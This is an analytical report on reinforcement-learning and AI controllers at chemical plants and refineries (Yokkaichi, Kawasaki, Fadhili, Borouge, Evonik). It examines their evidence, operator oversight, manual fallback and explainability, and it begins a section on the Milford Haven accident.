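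Hasegawa writes that under manual control the column made on-specification product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, but that the results depended on the operator's expertise. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, explains why the company chose this column in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). The company did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked well, so it looked for a process that still needed frequent adjustments by operators and had useful data.

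### Learning in small steps

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm in 2018 and named it Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible move a probability in each state of the plant. A simple learning program estimates how good each move is and switches to the one with the highest estimate. With little data, the estimates are poor and the switch can worsen performance. Zhu and Matsubara (2020), in *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this policy oscillation. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at Nara, also worked on FKDPP.

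Dynamic policy programming makes large changes of policy costly. *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022), which uses the method to teach robots, gives the formula. If each move leads to one known next state, it simplifies to:

V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a|s) × [ r + γV(s′) − (1/η) × log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, r is the reward for move a, and s′ is the state that follows. The number γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is a penalty that grows as the new policy π departs from the old policy π₀, and a smaller η gives it more weight.

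The formula has a simple solution. Let Q be the estimated value of a move, r + γV(s′). The best new policy multiplies each move's old probability by e^(ηQ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that η is 1 and that the latest data suggest opening a valve is better than closing it or leaving it alone:

| Move | Old probability | Estimated value Q | After one update | After two updates |
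|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close by 1% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Leave alone | 0.30 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Open by 1% | 0.10 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Without the penalty, the program would always open the valve after the first update. With it, the program opens the valve about a quarter of the time, so if the high estimate came from one lucky run, the next batch of data can correct it before the policy has moved far. Small steps don't guarantee that each update improves the policy, though, and Zhu and Matsubara knew of no general proof that it does in this family of methods. They proposed blending each new policy with the old one in a calculated proportion, and tested this on a maze and a simulated pendulum. A later version of such a controller can therefore be worse than an earlier one, so somebody has to test each new version.

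The program also needs a value for states it has never met exactly. A plain table won't do: six measurements with ten bands each already give a million states, and 24 measurements give 10²⁴. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis at Nara, solved this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The value of a move in a new state x is a weighted sum over stored samples x₁, x₂ and so on:

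Q(x) = α₁ × k(x, x₁) + α₂ × k(x, x₂) + …

With a common choice of kernel, k is 1 when the two states are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The amount of calculation depends on the number of stored samples, not the number of possible states. Cui used the method to teach a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap from a small number of attempts, in a task with 32 measurements and 625 possible actions.

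The remaining word, factorial, means that the program chooses a move for each valve separately. If each valve has five possible moves, nine valves have nearly two million combinations, but separate choices leave only 45 options to score. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a close relative of FKDPP that splits the actions in this way. In a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant, that program learned a stable policy and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This is impressive for a program that started with no model of the plant, but it gives no reason to think that FKDPP beats a good APC where one can work. Two valves have only 25 combinations, so the splitting matters much less at Yokkaichi. Separate choices also can't easily express a rule such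 as "open this valve only if the other one closes".

### Three water tanks and a reward

A small experiment gives the clearest published example of a reward. In Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, the equipment is a training rig in which water runs through three tanks, one below another. The program could change only the valve that feeds the top tank, and it had to hold the bottom tank at 30%. Water takes a while to get there, which makes the rig hard to run by hand. Every two seconds the program moved the valve by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3% and received a reward:

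R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The program received 3 points for a level of exactly 30%, 2.9 for 31% and none for an empty tank. Each trial began with an empty tank and lasted 200 moves, and the 30 trials took about four hours.

When the program read the instruments once per move, the level never settled. With four readings per move, which presumably let the program detect whether the levels were rising or falling, the level settled within 5 points of the target in 82 seconds. A PID loop took 208 seconds because it overshot. The learned policy opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the level reached 30%, much as an experienced operator allows for a delay. Takami and colleagues repeated the training ten times, and the results hardly differed.

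The PID loop did better on one measure, the average level after settling, which was 29.96% against 31.36% for the learned controller. The learned controller has no equivalent of the PID formula's term for correcting lasting errors, so it can stay slightly off target indefinitely. Takami and colleagues tuned the PID loop by a standard 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot, so a carefully tuned loop would have performed better.

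At Yokkaichi the reward must also cover heat, and Yokogawa has not published the formula. A made-up one shows what the designers had to decide:

R = −(points away from the target level) − w × (units of steam)

Suppose one setting leaves the level off target by 1 point and uses 10 units of steam, and another leaves it off by 3 points and uses 6 units. If w is 0.2, the settings score −3.0 and −4.2, so the program learns to use more steam to keep the level closer to target. If w is 1, they score −11 and −9, so it learns to use less steam and leave the level further off. Matsubara, quoted in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning and recommends building process knowledge into it. At this column, the operators' knowledge probably reached the controller mainly through the engineers who wrote the reward.

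### From the simulator to the valves

According to Yokogawa's 2022 announcement, engineers built the simulator from design information with software from a Yokogawa subsidiary, while Sakura says the team built it with actual plant data. Both may be true, because engineers usually take the equations from the design and then adjust them to match measurements. In either case, FKDPP learned how to move the valves through about 30 simulated trials, rather than by copying the operators.

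Engineers used the plant's records mainly to test the trained model. They ran it on past data and checked whether it was stable and what it did when problems had occurred. This test was limited because the log holds the results of the operators' moves and can't show what would have happened if the AI had moved a valve differently. The engineers also used their own judgement of the process, and sent the model back for more training if its behaviour was difficult to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

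The AI then ran in advisory mode for six months. It proposed valve openings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one proposal every 15 minutes, six months would give about 17,500 chances to compare the AI's proposals with an operator's judgement. The team checked whether the level was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. Sakura says the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. The companies haven't said how many proposals the operators rejected, which would be the most informative number from the period. Because rejected proposals never reached the column, advisory mode would have tested only the moves that looked sensible to operators, leaving the strangest ones untested until direct control.

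In January 2022 the software began setting the valves directly, within limits that engineers had written as rules. According to Sakura, the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms and interlocks stayed in force, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. They also checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability in plants, which a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager had helped write.

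### Thirty-five days and 40% less steam

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. At their old pace of one manual adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made 3,360 adjustments in that time. According to the companies, nobody took over by hand and the column made no off-specification product. Their target was 30 days, and the run ended only because the plant was due for its annual maintenance.

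The 35-day run is respectable but limited evidence of reliability. Hasegawa describes upsets under manual control as occasional. If they had happened at random about once a month, there would have been a 31% chance of seeing none in 35 days (e^(−35/30)). The run also took place entirely in winter. The following year is better evidence, since the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C between the seasons, the raw material changed from day to day, and the companies reported no problems. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of operation, including regular shutdowns, without a problem caused by the model.

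The widely repeated figure is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. The cut is therefore not 40% of the plant's steam, and need not be 40% of the heat that the column uses. Suppose that the column needs 100 units of heat, and that operators supplied 70 from waste heat and 30 from steam. A 40% cut would reduce the steam to 18 units. The column would still use 100 units of heat, but 12 more would come from waste heat that the plant used to throw away. The claimed 40% cut in carbon dioxide refers to the same steam.

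A cut of that size is plausible, because the supply of waste heat changes constantly and a person with other duties adjusts for it only every 15 minutes. An operator worried about the level also has reason to rely on steam, which is dependable. But the companies don't say which months of manual operation they used as the baseline or whether they corrected for weather, and they compared the AI with people of varying skill rather than with another controller.

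Every figure comes from the two companies. Hasegawa works for Yokogawa, which also sponsored Control Global's coverage. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* describes a 2025 award that FKDPP won from a panel of engineers, who rated entries for significance, novelty and breadth of use rather than measuring steam use at Yokkaichi. However, ENEOS Materials has run the controller for over four years and would have no obvious reason to do so if it didn't work.

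### Phone calls during the run

In an interview with the production team that Yokogawa published on its website, one of the four interviewees recalls that operators rang his cell phone several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. He says they were a little nervous because it could "do things with the valves that they had not thought of".

These calls came after six months of advisory mode, which the company credits with building trust. If operators had entered only the moves they agreed with during that time, they would not have seen the others made on the real column until the AI took direct control. The calls also qualify the headline result of 840 hours without a manual takeover. Some operators wanted to stop the AI, and had the power to, but asked a colleague first. Since the run was unbroken, either he told them to leave it on or they changed their minds. In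 hindsight that was the right decision, because the product stayed within specification. But the unbroken run reflects the operators' caution and their colleague's confidence as well as the controller's quality. An operator on a night shift who feels obliged to call before stopping the software has less of a veto than the published description suggests.

In later remarks, by contrast, one team member puts the reliability of the current model at "100%", and the team says operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to FKDPP. The team also says that a person can't operate two valves at the same time, that the AI sometimes makes moves that "humans would never think of", and that people can gain new know-how by watching it.

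The interviewees had run the column by hand and had years to notice if the controller behaved badly. Their confidence is good evidence that the level stays where it should, even though they were praising the product on its supplier's website and had won a company award for the project. It is much weaker evidence that they understand why it does, because an operator can come to trust a controller that has never let the level wander without being able to say what it will do when the rain starts.

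The claim about know-how is more interesting because it would mean that operators learn from the controller. Google's staff made a similar claim and named the lesson, which was to spread the load over more towers, but the Yokkaichi team names none. An operator who saw the AI open one valve while closing the other, and saw the level hold, might learn that the two moves cancel out. But the reason for a move may depend on the supply of waste heat an hour ago or a temperature on another screen, and the operator no longer has to test a guess by making the next move.

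The accounts also differ on how much work remains for the operators. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, the head of Yokogawa's products division, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that after the change the operator "did not need to do anything". Yokogawa's 2022 announcement says that only monitoring was needed, and "basically" no intervention. The production team's model holds the level within 5% of its target. The team would like to reach 2% and says this would further reduce the operators' workload, so some work must have remained.

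### The same model or a new one

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists robustness among the benefits, saying that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant made modifications during a routine shutdown. Tanoguchi writes that the same model did remain in use, and Matsubara takes this to imply robustness. According to a later account on Yokogawa's website, however, the plant started running a new version in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa had modified the model using ENEOS Materials' analyses and its own information on how the AI had behaved, and it describes the new version as more stable still.

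The two can be reconciled. The old model may have been good enough to continue, and the companies may have installed a better one anyway, which would fit the word "could". They may have meant a later shutdown, during the year that followed. Or they may have used "the same model" to mean the same design with new numbers in it. Neither company has said which explanation is correct.

If one model worked before and after the plant changed, the record is direct evidence that the model tolerates change. If engineers revised it in between, the record shows only that Yokogawa can update a model successfully, which is still useful. In that case, more than four years of good operation came from at least two models and the people who maintained them. The 2022 run tested the first model, so an engineer who wants to know how the present controller behaves in harsh weather should look at records from April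 2022 onwards.

The controller also does not seem to change by itself while it runs. In the interview, the plant's staff described separate versions. They were building a new model and planned to return to the current one if it didn't work. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), however, compares FKDPP to an engineer who never sleeps and is "constantly learning". Separate versions are better for operators and investigators, because a controller that changed every day would be harder to predict and harder to reconstruct after a fault.

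### What happens when someone switches it off

When asked whether they had worried about handing a real plant to AI, one of the team answered that they could simply stop it and go back to "normal DCS operation". For these two valves, that means manual operation. They had no automatic controller, which is why ENEOS Materials chose them. A person reads the level, judges the waste heat and the weather, and types in two numbers about every 15 minutes, or about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. With Google's software and BCOOLER, automatic rules take over instead.

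Before 2022, the operators at this column did this day and night. By 2026 they had not needed to for four years, apart from whatever the shutdowns required. Anyone who joined the team after January 2022 may never have done it for a full shift. The problem gets worse with time because the people best able to run the fallback are retiring, which is partly why the company adopted the AI. Hasegawa writes that the project would free the remaining staff for higher-value tasks, but someone will have to leave those tasks to take over when the AI stops.

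Operators would be most likely to stop the AI during a storm, a change in the feed, an instrument failure or some behaviour that alarmed them. They would take over with the valves where the AI had left them, perhaps in a combination that no person would have chosen. If the level were already 3 points above target and rising by 1 point every five minutes, it would leave the 5% band in ten minutes, which is less time than the operators used to allow between adjustments.

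The team can also fall back on the previous version of the model. This protects against a bad update and requires no skill in manual control. It doesn't help when the problem is in the plant, because both versions read the same instruments and move the same valves. It also doesn't help if the computer that runs the AI fails.

Practice would address much of this. Operators could drill on Yokogawa's simulator, since plants commonly use simulators for training, and could also run the column by hand for a week every few months. Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with the old rules to compare them fairly. Alternating the learned controller with manual control at Yokkaichi would likewise measure the current steam saving, and it would keep operators in practice. The manual weeks would use some extra steam, and operators would have to take back a job they were glad to lose. The companies do not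 describe such a routine in their published accounts.

### Faults the controller can't see

The AI handles normal disturbances in the column, such as rain, cold and a changing feed, on its own, and its record is good. For faults, ENEOS Materials relies on the rule-based limits, the alarms, the interlocks and the operators. All of these except the limits existed before the AI, and none depends on the AI working properly.

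A drifting level gauge is probably harder to notice than it was before 2022. Under manual operation, a person looked at the level, the heat and the valve positions together 96 times a day and might have noticed when they no longer matched. Under direct control, an operator still monitors the screen but has little reason to look further when the level reads exactly on target.

The controller's behavior in conditions outside its training is harder to assess. Yokogawa claims that its AI can deal "to a certain extent" with situations it has not met before, but doesn't specify the extent. In a state far from every stored sample, the similarities computed by the kernel are all close to 0. The estimated values of all the valve moves are then close to 0 too, and the program has no good basis for choosing one. The version at Yokkaichi may have protection against this, and its fixed limits would stop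 an extreme move in any case. But stopping an extreme move doesn't produce the right one, so the column would need an operator who knew what to do.

### Who can explain a valve move

If the AI closes a valve at 3 a.m., the plant's DCS and data logger should hold the level, the temperatures and both valve positions, so a shift engineer can establish what the AI did and under what conditions. The reason it closed the valve is in the model, which Yokogawa built. JSR supplied the plant information, chose the problem and evaluated the AI's safety, while Yokogawa designed the AI system and took on maintenance. The two companies shared the work of connecting the AI to the DCS.

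An engineer with access to the model could go further. FKDPP scores every possible move in every state, so the engineer could recover the scores for 3 a.m. and see by how much closing the valve had beaten the alternatives. Because the kernel method computes each score as a sum over stored samples, the engineer could also list the simulated moments that contributed most to it, which a neural network doesn't offer. The move had a sound basis if those moments resembled the real conditions at 3 a.m., but a poor one if they came from a simulated summer with plenty of waste heat. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" as a feature of FKDPP, but does not describe how FKDPP produces explanations or who at the plant can get them.

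In the engineers' review before deployment, the model's behaviour seems to have counted as explained if people who knew the process could work out a plausible reason for it. That is a sensible test, and it means that somebody on the project could once account for most of what the model did. Operators on shift could not always do so, which is why they telephoned. An engineer's explanation from 2021 may also not fit the version that started in April 2022.

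ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa diagnosed the Yokkaichi controller together. ENEOS Materials analysed the AI's behaviour and passed on the data, and the team recalls that Yokogawa's staff commented on it daily during the project. The pandemic kept them from meeting in person until the final debriefing, but weekly online meetings were enough. Later customers should not expect daily comments, because this was a government-subsidised project that Yokogawa wanted to show the world. For simpler equipment, Yokogawa already sells a service that, according to Tanoguchi, lets people who are not AI experts create and install a control model. They will be able to build a controller without knowing how it works, and will have to ask Yokogawa when it does something odd.

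## Larger deployments: the Kawasaki refinery, Fadhili, Borouge and Evonik

The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves, while a different system at the Kawasaki refinery near Tokyo moves 13 at once on a single unit. ENEOS, which owns the refinery, developed that system with Preferred Networks. Yokogawa's technology now also runs part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Honeywell has tested software in Abu Dhabi that is meant to handle faults as well as normal operation. The German company Evonik leaves the final decision to its operators.

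### From a two-day trial to continuous operation

ENEOS and Preferred Networks began working together in 2019 because ENEOS's experienced operators were ageing and the company expected a shortage of them. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes their first published result, a two-day run on the refinery's butadiene unit. The software has run that unit continuously since January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023), and a crude oil unit since January 2024, according to ENEOS (2024).

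| Unit | Sensors | Factors | Valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene, two-day trial, announced December 2021 | Not stated | 25 | 12 |
| Butadiene, continuous from January 2023 | 363 | 13 | 9 |
| Crude oil, continuous from January 2024 | 930 | 24 | 13 |

A factor here is a quantity that the software is meant to keep near its target, such as a temperature or a product property. ENEOS also calls the 13 factors "controlled elements", but they are not valves.

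The butadiene system controlled twelve valves in the trial but nine in continuous operation, and neither company has explained why. The engineers may have found that nine were enough to run the unit. Or they may have left three difficult valves to the operators, in which case "autonomous operation" covers less of the unit than it did during the trial.

Both companies say that the software is more economical and efficient than manual operation, but they give no percentages. Their graphs show a product property staying closer to its target under the software, and ENEOS points out that this lets the unit run nearer its limits. The best evidence that the system works is that ENEOS kept using it and then extended it to a harder unit.

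ENEOS's AI plant control has not spread quickly. In 2020 the company planned to start at Kawasaki and then equip all its refineries. In February 2024 it told a government council in slides that this kind of AI was especially difficult and that it expected long development projects, and it asked for long-term subsidies. In August 2026 its web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still listed only the two Kawasaki units.

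### Why a change of crude oil is hard

ENEOS says crude switching is one of the main disturbances on the crude unit, and has published a graph showing the software keeping the unit stable during a switch. ENEOS doesn't explain why switching is difficult, but the reason follows from basic engineering.

A crude unit heats the oil and separates it by boiling point into naphtha (a raw material for petrol), kerosene, diesel and a heavy residue. The proportions vary from crude to crude. A unit processing 1,000 cubic metres an hour of a crude that is 15% kerosene draws off 150 cubic metres of kerosene an hour. If it switches to a crude that is 11% kerosene and the kerosene valve keeps drawing off 150, 40 of them are now heavier liquid that belongs in the diesel, and the kerosene fails its specification. The other products and the furnace need new flows too.

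These changes are needed at different times. The new crude mixes with the old in the pipes and reaches the heat exchangers before it reaches the column. The hot products leaving the column preheat the incoming crude, so changing any product's flow also changes the feed temperature. An experienced operator starts moving some valves before the instruments show any change.

Crude switches are also a small part of the log. If a refinery switches crudes every three days and each transition lasts four hours, only about 6% of the records come from transitions. With 20 crudes there are 380 possible switches, and five years of operation contain about 600 switches, so each kind appears less than twice on average. A model has to handle many kinds by analogy with others. ENEOS hasn't said how many switches were in the training data, or how the software handles a crude that the refinery has never processed.

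### What the companies have published about the method

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document on seven industrial AI projects from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives the fullest description of the Kawasaki design. It covers the design as of March 2021, before the trial. Engineers used supervised regression, fitting a model to historical process data so that it predicts later values, such as a product's properties or a flow rate. Unlike at Yokkaichi, they trained the model mainly on real records, and according to Preferred Networks they added simulated data.

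A chart from the 2021 trial plots the software's forecast of a sensor value if nothing were adjusted alongside the actual value. The forecast rises above the upper limit, while the actual value stayed within the range because the software had acted. The software seems to combine a model of the plant with some way of choosing adjustments, much like Google's system.

But Preferred Networks also says that the software predicts "valve operation requirements" from past data on sensors and valves, which could mean that part of it imitates the operators. The companies haven't explained how the software turns a forecast into nine or 13 valve movements. In slides written before the trial, ENEOS (2020) said that it wanted the AI to surpass veteran operators and find relationships in the data that people had missed, which a system that only imitated operators would be poorly suited to do.

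The slides also state that the software should keep the unit within its permitted range during a disturbance (stabilisation) and find the most profitable way to run it the rest of the time (optimisation). The Liaison Council's document adds that, for optimisation, the designers would convert production and energy use into a single sum of money. When an operator sees the furnace fuel increase, the software may therefore be adding fuel either to compensate for cold crude or to make more product.

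### Following thirteen valves

ENEOS lists moving more valves at once as a benefit of the system, but doing so also makes the system harder to follow. That last claim rests on arithmetic, because the companies have published no test of what their operators can follow.

An operator of the crude unit needs a rough idea of how each of the 13 valves affects each of the 24 factors. That makes 312 possible effects, many of them presumably negligible. Nobody needs to consider every combination of valve moves, of which there are about 1.6 million if each valve can open, close or stay put.

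Watching the valves one at a time doesn't solve this, because a move can make sense only in combination with another. Suppose opening valve A by 1% lowers a product's density by 3 units and a column temperature by 2 degrees, while opening valve B by 1% raises the density by 1 unit and the temperature by 2 degrees. To lower the density by 2 units without changing the temperature, the software opens both valves by 1%. An operator who knows the density is too high and looks only at valve B sees it moving the wrong way. The operator can work out the reason by looking at valve A, but in a system with 13 valves, the reason may involve five of them.

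In steady running, the software can use its 13 valves to hold at most 13 of the 24 factors exactly on target, so at least 11 have to vary within their permitted ranges. Someone looking at the screen can't tell whether a temperature is drifting because the software has given it low priority or because something has gone wrong.

The valve positions that a DCS traditionally displays show none of this. Operators would need to see which factor is heading for a limit, what the forecast is with and without the planned moves, which valves the software is moving together to control that factor, and which factors it is letting drift. The chart from the 2021 trial already shows part of this for one factor, but ENEOS hasn't said whether operators have anything like it on their screens. Twenty-four such charts would be too many to watch, so a useful display would probably show only the two or three factors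 driving the current moves. It would also reproduce the model's mistakes, so a forecast based on a faulty sensor would give operators a clear and convincing explanation for a bad move.

### What Kawasaki's operators are left with

ENEOS wants plant operation to be "independent of human skills". This is an improvement in one sense, since the quality of the kerosene shouldn't depend on who is on shift. But ENEOS's 2020 roadmap leads to refineries that run automatically while people monitor them, which would give new operators little practice at running a plant.

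Many of Kawasaki's operators presumably still remember running these units by hand, since the software took over only in 2023 and 2024. They may know less about the software than Yokkaichi's operators, who spent six months reviewing proposals before direct control began. Kawasaki's system was designed to control the plant directly from the start, with operators monitoring. The companies describe a trial and further tests, but no period when the software only advised operators.

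The Liaison Council's document lists among the expected benefits that fewer people could keep the plant running during an epidemic. That depends on the software running too. If operators had to control the 13 valves by hand, and each needed an adjustment every 15 minutes like the two at Yokkaichi, they would make 52 adjustments an hour, or about one every 70 seconds. The work may be easier than that, because ENEOS's control rooms already had some advanced control before the AI arrived, but the company hasn't said what takes over when it switches the software off.

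Interlocks and safety valves protect against faults independently of the software, and the designers planned to confine the software's moves to a safe range. ENEOS also had other anomaly-detection tools at all its sites by February 2024. It hoped to spot equipment trouble by comparing forecasts with measurements, as Google's site teams did with their gas meters.

The 2021 design requires the system to announce "this is an unknown field" when conditions go beyond its training, and it should rarely miss such a case. This is more demanding than checking each sensor against its usual range. Suppose the log contains furnace temperatures from 340 to 370°C and feed rates from 600 to 1,000 cubic metres an hour, but the high temperatures always came with high feed rates. A reading of 368°C at 620 cubic metres an hour is within both ranges, but the plant has never run that way. The document doesn't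 specify what should happen after the warning. If the operators take over, the conditions will probably be unfamiliar to them too.

The designers also wanted to bring the number of alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. Fewer nuisance alarms would make the remaining ones more informative. But a controller that compensates well for the weather will also compensate for a slowly failing heat exchanger by burning more fuel. No alarm will sound until it can't compensate any further, so someone has to monitor fuel use to catch the fault earlier. ENEOS plans to move people freed by automation to checking equipment, which could help if it happens.

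Diagnosis is probably easier at Kawasaki than for an ordinary customer. ENEOS helped develop the system, a head-office group oversees its digital projects, and Preferred Networks has a commercial reason to help because the two companies want to sell the system to others. An engineer with the stored data could rerun a forecast and see which limit the software was avoiding. Finding out why it used valves 3, 7 and 11 instead of others would require knowing the part of the method that the companies haven't described. In slides from 2020, the Liaison Council listed obstacles to using AI in plants, including the lack of a clear cause for an AI's output and the difficulty plant companies have in developing AI themselves. Refineries that buy the finished package will face both problems without having helped develop it.

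### Fadhili: several agents on one unit

Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia uses Yokogawa's FKDPP, the reinforcement learning method used at Yokkaichi, on its acid gas removal unit. Natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which form acids with water. The unit washes them out with a solution of amine, a chemical that binds to both, then heats the solution with steam to release the gases so that it can reuse the amine. Circulating more amine than necessary is safe but wastes steam and pumping power, while circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the gas.

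Yokogawa (2025) says that several coordinated agents (separately trained control programs) now control this process directly. Engineers trained and evaluated them in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit. Yokogawa reports that the process uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needs far fewer manual interventions. These are initial results from an unfinished evaluation, and Yokogawa doesn't give the baseline.

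The amine and steam savings are at least consistent with each other. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, steam use should fall by about the same proportion, because most of the steam goes to heating the amine. The simplest explanation is that operators had been circulating much more amine than necessary and the agents circulate less. A better setpoint could achieve some of the same saving, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning was needed.

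Trade coverage makes the project sound more settled. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the agents find their strategies "without predefined models", although they trained in a simulator, which is a model that engineers built. The article also claims that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but omits the qualification Yokogawa usually adds.

Operators still intervene at Fadhili, though Yokogawa doesn't say when or how often, or how many valves the agents move. The existing safety functions stay in place. Splitting the work among agents might make each one easier to understand, but it also means an investigator has to check how the agents interact. For example, an agent that sets the amine flow might cut it, making the solution hotter, and a second agent that sets the steam might cut that in response. If the gas then goes off specification, each agent may have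 acted reasonably given its own inputs, and the fault may lie in the combination. An engineer would need both agents' records, in time order, to diagnose it.

### Borouge: software for the abnormal cases

Honeywell's project for Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, aims to automate the response to faults, which people mostly handle at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki while the software handles normal running. Honeywell (2026) describes Experion Cognition, which it demonstrated at Borouge's Ruwais complex, as software that detects and resolves abnormal situations for the operator. The company says the product will let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would.

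It is unclear how much the software does without a person. Honeywell says the software makes both "recommendations and automated decisions", but doesn't say which decisions are automated. The head of Honeywell's process automation business says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but according to the same release, Borouge's part is a proof of concept. Borouge will then continue to demonstrate the technology and consider where else to use it. Honeywell planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026.

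Published figures are limited. Middle East AI News' *Borouge completes AI autonomous operations proof of concept*, a newsletter article written with AI assistance, reports estimates that efficiency could rise by up to 20%, downtime could fall by 20% and operating costs could fall by up to 15%. None of these are measured results. The article also reports that Honeywell ran its trial on one of the site's crackers (units that break down hydrocarbons to make ethylene) and that Yokogawa was working on a separate trial at another.

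The only performance figure Honeywell gives is that the software predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in several pilots. That is useful: if a vessel's level rises 1 percentage point a minute and the alarm sounds at 80%, an eight-minute warning lets the operator act at 72%. But an average warning time is of little use to an operator without the number of alarms the software missed and the number of false warnings it gave. False warnings become hard to count once people or software start acting on the warnings, because the log contains no alarm whether the warning was false or the action prevented the alarm.

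An inexperienced operator is poorly prepared to tell them apart. If the software also handles abnormal events, that operator will rarely manage one from beginning to end, and the events the software can't handle will be the worst ones to learn on.

Honeywell announced another customer, the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, in October 2026. According to Chemical Processing, the use of Honeywell's software there is still only planned. It is meant to identify production constraints and support operating decisions.

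### Evonik: the operator decides

Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses its software more cautiously at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The software recommends operating conditions on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to use them.

Evonik trained its AI models on simulated data rather than plant history because, it argues, historical data capture only a fraction of a plant's possible states. Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem with their chillers. Engineers built a conventional simulation from physical laws and laboratory measurements, checked it against real operating data, and ran more than a million operating scenarios through it. They then trained the AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation can take hours to find a good operating point, while the trained models recommend one within seconds. Evonik calls them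 grey-box models because they combine physics that engineers can inspect with a learned part that they can't.

One application is separating 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of steam. Plants like this often make the product purer than customers require as a safety margin, and the models show operators how much of that margin they can give up under current conditions.

Evonik's researchers reported in October 2026 that daily steam use in this process had fallen by an average of 6% after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, with the product still within its specification. Chemical Processing writes that the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction, which is the right wording for a before-and-after comparison. Daily steam use also falls when a plant makes less product, but Evonik's own article gives the reduction as about 6% in specific steam consumption, meaning steam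 per tonne of product, which would rule out that explanation. The reduction could still have come from a change in the feed, or from operators taking more care over steam because, as the article mentions, energy had become much more expensive.

The article also reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%. If all the emissions came from making steam and each tonne of steam caused the same amount, the two percentages would match. The larger figure may cover other equipment or a different period, or the plant may have cut steam from the boiler with the highest emissions per tonne. The team hopes to save 9 to 18% eventually, but that figure is a projection.

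Evonik's 6% saving is much less than the 40% cut in steam at Yokkaichi, but Yokkaichi had free waste heat to use in place of steam. We can learn little from Evonik's figure about how much an operator's review reduces savings, because nobody ran the same column with and without that review.

A recommended operating point changes more slowly than 13 valves do, so an operator has time to review it. Anyone who doubts a recommendation can ask an engineer to run the full simulation for the same conditions and compare the results. If they differ, the learned part is at fault. If they agree and the column still runs poorly, the engineer should check the simulation's assumptions or the plant's instruments. Kawasaki may have no such simulation to compare against, because its model came mainly from the log.

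Evonik may not keep this arrangement, because it is developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems and wants its C4 plants to become a self-optimising network. Google's operators asked for automatic transfer too, when the advice became too much work to carry out. Evonik's operators have had the dashboard for about two years, and a record of which recommendations they rejected, and why, would be the best guide to what the automatic version still gets wrong.

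## Milford Haven, Texas City and Toledo: accidents in which operators misread the plant

No company that runs a learned controller has reported a serious accident with one, so the best evidence on how operators lose track of what an automated plant is doing comes from refineries with ordinary control systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated an explosion at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated accidents at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. In all three accidents, liquid built up in equipment that should have held little or none, and the control room operators realized this too late.

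### Milford Haven, 1994: a valve that looked open

At about 9 a.m. on 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units. The cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, kept running. At 1:23 p.m. about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded, injuring 26 people.

The trouble began at the debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane from naphtha. The storm interrupted the flow of liquid, and the control system closed the valve at the column's outlet to keep the column from running empty. When the flow returned, the system signalled the valve to open. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the valve as open when it was shut. Pumps went on filling the column. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system,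 into pipes that led to the flare (the burner that disposes of waste gas). Those pipes were not designed for so much liquid, and one broke.

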